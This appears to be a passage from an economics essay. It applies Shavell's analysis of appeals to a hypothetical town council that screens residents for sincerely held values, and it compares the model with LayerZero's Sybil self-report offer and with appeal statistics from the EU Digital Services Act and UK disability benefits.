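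### Why wrongly judged people appeal more often

The legal economist Steven Shavell asked in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) why courts let losing parties appeal instead of just spending more on trials. Better trials cost more in every case, while appeals cost money only when someone brings one. If most people who appeal were judged wrongly, society corrects many errors for little money. This also explains why the losing party starts the appeal, since a higher court that picked its own cases wouldn't know where the mistakes were.

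This works even if litigants are dishonest, as long as they respond to their chances of winning. In *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (2003), Shavell gives an example in which winning an appeal is worth $100,000. The appeals court reverses 80 percent of mistaken decisions and 30 percent of correct ones, so an appeal is worth $80,000 on average after a mistake and $30,000 after a correct decision. If appealing costs $50,000, only the victims of mistakes will appeal. If it costs $10,000, everyone who loses will appeal, and the state can add a $40,000 fee to deter those who lost correctly. If it costs $100,000, nobody will appeal, and the state can pay half. Some fee or subsidy will always work if the court is more likely to reverse a mistake than a correct decision.

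Shavell also gives a condition for having appeals at all. Suppose an uncorrected error does $500,000 of harm, and an appeal costs the parties and the court $150,000 in total. If the appeals court misses one error in five, each error leads to an average loss of $250,000 ($150,000 plus a fifth of $500,000), which is half the loss without appeals.

### Setting the price of an appeal

A flagged resident in the town faces a similar choice. Let A be what an appeal costs her in money, time and trouble. Sincere holders win with probability r_s and adopters with probability r_a. The extra unit is worth v to a sincere holder and g to an adopter. Only sincere holders will appeal if

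r_a g < A < r_s v.

Suppose the appeals panel restores the weight of 70 percent of sincere appellants and 20 percent of adopters, and that the unit is worth 10 to everyone. The price of an appeal then has to be between 2 and 7. The table shows average results for the 55 flagged residents, 15 sincere and 40 adopters.

| | No appeals | Free appeals | Price between 2 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere holders who regain their weight | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
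| Adopters who regain their weight | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Misplaced units in the town | 25 | 22.5 | 14.5 |
| Share of adopters who end up without extra weight | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | – | 34% | 70% |

Free appeals barely improve on exclusion, because the panel returns almost as many units to adopters as to sincere holders. They also weaken deterrence. The effective detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.64, so an adopter keeps his weight with probability 0.36 instead of 0.2. Someone who would lose 3 by changing his values, and gain 10 if he kept his weight, would expect to lose 1 without appeals but gain 0.6 with them. Seven new adopters like him would cancel the improvement.

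A well-chosen price restores just as many sincere holders and no adopters. The price should be near the bottom of the range, because only sincere people pay it. At a price of 3, the 15 sincere holders pay 45 in total to regain units worth 105. The panel also hears only 15 cases, whereas carefully interviewing everyone who holds the value would take 200 interviews.

The calculation assumes that the extra unit is worth the same to both groups, which is plausible because an adopter also cares about the common by the time he appeals. But if the unit were worth more than 3.5 times as much to adopters, they would be willing to pay more for an appeal than sincere holders would, despite their poorer chances. Any single price high enough to deter adopters would then also deter the sincere holders the appeal is meant for.

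It also assumes that flagged residents know which group they belong to. Shavell notes that appeals correct fewer errors when litigants can't tell whether the court made one. A resident usually knows his own history better than the council does, but some adopters will have persuaded themselves that they would have come to love the common anyway. If ten of the 40 have done so, they will pay the 3 because they expect to win 70 percent of the time, but only two of them will win.

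### A panel that notices who appeals

If only sincere people appeal, the panel can infer that every appellant is sincere. It will then be tempted to restore all fifteen, including the four or five with weak evidence. But if appeals were certain to succeed, adopters would appeal too, paying 3 to regain a unit worth 10.

Shavell's model assumed that appeals judges look only at what happened at trial and infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. Edward Schwartz criticized this assumption in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*. In *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996), Shavell defended it as a description of what judges do. Teachers of civil procedure had told him that citing the appeal as a reason for the judgment would look unseemly and might be grounds for reversal.

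Courts can enforce this by confining the appeal to the trial record. A council can't do that, because a wrongly flagged resident may need to show the panel something new. The council can still tell the panel to decide on the evidence alone, but it would then be asking the panel to reject people the panel has good reason to believe. Exclusion had the same enforcement problem once it had deterred all the adopters.

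Appeals may also improve the original decisions. Shavell argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006) that the threat of an appeal leads adjudicators to decide better, and that it takes few resources if they can foresee appeals and decide in ways that avoid them. Officials who run the council's test might check a gardener's file more carefully if a reversal would embarrass them. However, Shavell's earlier work implies that a system with appeals should spend less on getting the first decision right, because appeals reduce the harm from errors. A council that did this would put more sincere people through an appeal.

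### Sincere people who can't afford to appeal

A fee or time requirement that deters people who are unlikely to win an appeal also deters people who would struggle to meet it. For a gardener who works nights, a fee or a lost afternoon might be two and a half times the burden it is for most residents. If the burden is 3 for most residents, it is 7.5 for her, which is more than the 7 she can expect to gain, so she doesn't appeal. A comfortable adopter, for whom the same requirement is a burden of only 1, will appeal.

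It helps to make the fee a deposit, F, that appellants get back if they win. A sincere appellant loses the deposit 30 percent of the time, and an adopter 80 percent. An adopter stays away if 0.8F is more than 2, and a sincere holder appeals if 0.3F is less than 7. Any deposit between 2.5 and about 23 therefore separates them, a much wider range than 2 to 7. With a deposit of 3, a sincere appellant loses only 0.9 on average. The gardener's expected burden is 2.25, so the appeal is worthwhile for her.

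She still has to find the money first, and a refund doesn't make up for lost wages unless the council pays those too. The council could waive the deposit for people on low incomes, which would let poor adopters, but not rich ones, appeal for free.

Fees stop some appeals. The British government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the UK's immigration and asylum tribunal struck out 17 percent of the cases it closed between April and June 2026 because the appellant had not paid the fee, up from 9 percent a year earlier. Appellants won 38 percent of the cases that judges decided. The figures don't show how many of the unpaid appeals would have succeeded, or whether people dropped them because they couldn't afford the fee or because they expected to lose.

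In *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2009), Shavell suggests another way to help people who can't afford a full hearing, which is to let appellants choose between a full appeal and a cheaper preliminary review. In the review, the court decides whether the case deserves a full hearing. In his example, an appeal costs $100,000, a review costs $20,000, and correcting an error is worth $250,000. The review shows whether the chance of success is 90 percent or 10 percent. If the initial chance of success is below about 23 percent, the case isn't worth pursuing. Between 23 and 69 percent it should go to review, and above that straight to a full appeal.

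A full hearing is a burden of 7.5 for the gardener. Suppose a review is a burden of only 0.5 and has the same two outcomes as in Shavell's example. Because her overall chance of winning is 70 percent, she has a three-in-four chance of good news from the review. She goes on to a hearing, which she will probably win, only if the news is good. She can now expect a small gain, so she applies. But the review also attracts adopters, who have a one-in-eight chance of good news and a burden of only 0.2. If all 40 apply, four or five will regain their weight. To keep them away, the council would have to raise the burden of a review for an ordinary adopter above 0.75.

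### Sincere people who are hard to believe

The 70 percent success rate is also an average. A gardener who came to care about the common in the same month as the announcement may have little evidence to show the panel. If she has only a 30 percent chance of winning, the range of deposits that admits her and deters adopters shrinks to between 2.5 and 4.3. If her chance is 20 percent or lower, no deposit can deter adopters without also deterring her.

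For the same reason, the council can't provide an appeal just by running its test again. If the test flagged her because of when she started caring, it will flag her again, because that date hasn't changed. Repeating the test will clear almost nobody, including people whose preferences are sincere.

A repeat corrects more mistakes if part of the original error was chance, such as a tired interviewer. But even a fully independent second run would clear only about ten of the 15 sincere holders who were flagged, because 12 of them are gardeners, whom the test flags 40 percent of the time. The council might expect 13 or 14 to be cleared, since the test clears 90 percent of all sincere holders. The second run would also clear eight adopters.

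Sending the case to different people corrects mistakes that come from the panel, as with the asylum judges who disagreed widely about similar cases. But every panel would see the same date, so mistakes that come from the evidence would remain, and a useful appeal needs evidence the test didn't use.

### Evidence about where a value came from

Good evidence of sincerity is much more common among sincere holders than among adopters. Suppose that 40 percent of the wrongly flagged residents can produce a record of caring about the common before anyone had heard of the reward, such as an old letter to the newspaper, and that 5 percent of flagged adopters can. Six sincere holders and two adopters would then have such a record, so a flagged resident who has one is sincere with probability 75 percent, up from 27 percent. A flagged resident without one is still sincere with probability 19 percent.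 Having a record is therefore much stronger evidence of sincerity than lacking one is of adoption.

An early record doesn't always show that the present value is sincere. A resident might have been mildly fond of the common and deliberately strengthened that fondness when the council announced the reward. The record also has to date from before people expected a reward, because anyone who saw the policy coming could have prepared for it.

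If a person acted against his own interest, as when a shopkeeper opposes a car park next to his shop, that helps to clear him only if he did so before the reward could have changed him. The most useful cases may be those of people who couldn't get the reward when they took up the value. If a gardener joined while she lived outside the town, and so had no vote, her concern can't have been a way of getting a second vote unless she was already planning to move. Her history resembles the hypothetical one used in the counterfactual-dependence test.

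Persistence after the council withdraws the reward is weak evidence of sincerity, because most adopters will carry on too. If 95 percent of sincere holders and 90 percent of adopters carry on, persistence raises the probability that a flagged resident is sincere from 27 to only 28 percent. Giving up is slightly stronger evidence of insincerity, though some sincere people will give up because the council's treatment has put them off.

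Witness testimony has the same limitation. An adopter's friends can truthfully describe his devotion to the common, but that only confirms what the council already believed, unless they knew him before the announcement and can explain what changed.

### Evidence made for the hearing

Publishing reasons for decisions helps sincere people prepare an appeal, but it also teaches adopters what the panel accepts. Suppose adopters learn enough to raise their success rate from 20 to 50 percent. If appeals are free, 20 of the 40 flagged adopters regain their weight and the effective detection rate falls to 0.4. If the council charges for appeals, the price has to be between 5 and 7 instead of between 2 and 7, so sincere holders also pay more.

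Evidence is harder to fake if someone else made and dated it at the time without knowing it would matter. The conservation club's old attendance sheets are therefore better evidence than a diary. But a panel that relied only on institutional records would favor people who join clubs over those who walk on the common alone. It would also repeat the mistake of the Austrian asylum rule that disregarded new convictions.

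The council might do better to ask for an explanation it can check. A resident who says a friend introduced her to the garden can name the friend, and the garden's records may show when she first came. Latecomers can offer such evidence too, and they would usually need someone else's help to invent it. It doesn't rule out a mixed motive, but it gives the panel something to consider besides the date of the announcement.

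### Offering a reduced weight without a test

The council could also use residents' knowledge of their own motives before it tests anyone. It could let each person who holds the value choose between two options:

- accept a reduced weight w with no test and no questions, or
- claim the full extra unit and take the test, with no extra weight if it flags him.

An adopter who takes the test keeps an average of 0.2 of a unit, because the test misses him one time in five. A sincere holder keeps an average of 0.9. If each chooses the higher average, adopters will accept any offer between 0.2 and 0.9, and sincere holders will choose the test. But the test flags the gardeners, who are also sincere, 40 percent of the time, so they keep an average of only 0.6 and will turn down only offers below that. An offer must therefore be between 0.2 and 0.6 to separate all sincere holders from adopters.

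The table shows what four offers would do in the main example, with 30 gardeners, 120 other sincere holders and 50 adopters.

| Offer w | Who accepts | Units adopters keep | Units sincere holders lose | Misplaced units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Nobody | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.25 | Adopters | 12.5 | 15 | 27.5 |
| 0.5 | Adopters | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 0.7 | Adopters and gardeners | 35 | 12 | 47 |

Separating the groups doesn't by itself make the weights more accurate. Adopters must be offered at least as much as they could expect from the test, and sincere people still lose 15 units to the test. An offer just above 0.2 leaves as many misplaced units as exclusion. It only replaces an adopter's one-in-five chance of a whole unit with a guaranteed fifth of a unit.

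The offer also leaves the council with 50 fewer people to test, so it can examine the remaining 150 more carefully and allow them to appeal. If appeals are free, an adopter who claims the full unit can expect 0.36, so the offer has to be higher than that. If an appeal has a price that only sincere holders will pay, the offer can stay just above 0.2, and misplaced units fall to about 14.5.

The offer also gives the council a group of known adopters, which it did not have before. It could estimate d by running its test on them. The estimate would probably be too high, because people who expect the test to catch them are the most likely to accept the offer.

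A standing offer also affects people who haven't yet changed their values. Someone who would gain 10 from a full unit and lose 3 by changing will adopt the value if the council guarantees him more than 0.3 of a unit. The council therefore has to keep the offer between 0.2 and 0.3 to separate existing adopters without attracting people like him. A single unexpected offer wouldn't have this effect, but people would come to expect an offer made every year.

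As with plea bargains, the people who refuse the deal are then nearly all innocent, but the council still has to test them because otherwise everyone would claim the full unit. Some sincere people will also accept the deal. A gardener who dislikes risk may prefer a guaranteed half unit to a 60 percent chance of the whole unit she is entitled to. The council can spare her some embarrassment by calling the smaller weight "untested" instead of treating it as a confession.

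### LayerZero's offer to its users

In 2024, the company LayerZero made an offer of this kind while it was giving away digital tokens. Its software connects blockchains, the shared ledgers on which people trade cryptocurrency. Almost six million wallet addresses had used the software, and the company wanted to give tokens to the users most likely to stay. Some people had created many addresses, called *Sybil* addresses, and made trivial transactions with them, such as sending one cent back and forth, to collect more than one share.

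*Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024), the company's announcement of 3 May, gave such users 14 days to report themselves. Those who did would get 15 percent of their intended allocation, "no questions asked". The company would then publish a list of the Sybil addresses it had found, and those addresses would get nothing. After that, members of the public could report other addresses and collect 10 percent of the tokens those addresses would have received.

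A user who cared only about his average return should have come forward if he thought the company had more than an 85 percent chance of catching him. The town's test catches 80 percent of adopters, so a 15 percent offer there would attract nobody who knew the test's catch rate.

Before the deadline, the company's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, announced that users had disclosed 100,000 of their own addresses, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. He said this was about what he had expected, and thought such a large confirmed set would help the company find others who had used the same software or similar methods. After the deadline, the company published a preliminary list of 800,000 suspected addresses, or 13 percent of the total, as Qureshi reported in *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List*.

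If close to 100,000 addresses were self-reported in the end, they were only a small minority of those suspected. This is hard to interpret. One person could own thousands of addresses, so the share of people who confessed might be larger or smaller. Some of the rest may have been honest users flagged by mistake. Others may have gambled on escaping, distrusted the offer, or not thought of themselves as cheats. In its announcement, the company tried to address that last possibility by telling readers that if they thought they were Sybils, they probably were.

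The bounty drew more reports than the company could handle, and ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* describes a resulting pause of a day or two. Pellegrino suggested requiring a bond of about 0.02 ether, a cryptocurrency, from anyone who made a report. That would discourage careless accusers, just as a deposit discourages weak appeals. A council would be unwise to pay residents to denounce each other at all, since the gardeners would be an easy target.

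The comparison with the council is also limited because LayerZero was looking for duplicate accounts, not acquired values. People know how many wallets they have, and their transactions leave a public record, but they may not know why they came to love a common, and there is no similar record of the reason.

### How often appeals succeed

Large appeal systems show how often reviewers change a decision when somebody challenges it. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account, first by complaining to the platform and then by going to an independent body outside the courts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives overall results for both routes. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that is free to users, gives more detail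 in its *Transparency Report* (2026).

Similarly, a claimant of Personal Independence Payment, Britain's main disability benefit, first asks the benefits department to reconsider its decision and can then appeal to a tribunal. *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the department's statistics for England and Wales, covers the reconsiderations, and *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* covers the hearings.

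| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves | About two years to February 2026 | 30% |
| All independent bodies, for three large platforms | First half of 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, removed posts | April 2025 to March 2026 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, suspended accounts | April 2025 to March 2026 | 35% |
| Benefits department | Five years to April 2026 | 28% |
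| Benefit tribunal, at a hearing | April to June 2026 | 67% |

The platforms' reversal rate may have risen recently. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates that very large platforms reversed their original decisions in 39 percent of the 45 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. This figure is less certain than the others because it comes from a personal blog and relies on the platforms' own reports.

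The figures for Appeals Centre Europe cover only cases in which it saw the disputed material. In 72 percent of its roughly 10,000 decisions, the platform sent nothing and the Centre found for the user by default. Those decisions aren't binding, so a user may win without getting anything back. If 72 percent of the original files were missing and the council's panel restored people's weight in all those cases, adopters would win 78 percent of their appeals and the effective detection rate would fall to 0.18.

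In both systems, outside reviewers mostly changed a larger share of decisions than the organization that made them did. This fits the argument against repeating the same test but doesn't prove it, because the cases that reach an outside reviewer are a selected group. Shavell reports that about three quarters of appeals in American courts fail, although appeal judges are also independent of the trial court.

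A reversal rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the original decisions are wrong. In the town, 34 percent of appeals succeed when they are free and 70 percent succeed at a well-chosen price, although the test makes the same mistakes in both cases. The gap is even larger in the benefit figures. Tribunals overturn 67 percent of the disability decisions that reach a hearing, but over the five years to December 2025 they overturned only 3 percent of all the department's initial decisions that followed an assessment.

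Most disputes end before a hearing. Of the claimants who asked for reconsideration of an initial decision, 34 percent went on to appeal, and the department conceded 19 percent of those appeals before the tribunal heard them. Some of the claimants who did not appeal presumably knew their cases were weak, as Shavell's argument predicts. Others may have been too ill or too tired to continue. The tribunal took an average of 37 weeks to close a social security case.

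The council would have the same difficulty interpreting a flagged resident's failure to appeal. To find out what it means, the council could review the cases of a few randomly chosen residents who didn't appeal, as carefully as if they had. If many of them turned out to be sincere, the appeal would be too expensive or too discouraging, however high its success rate.
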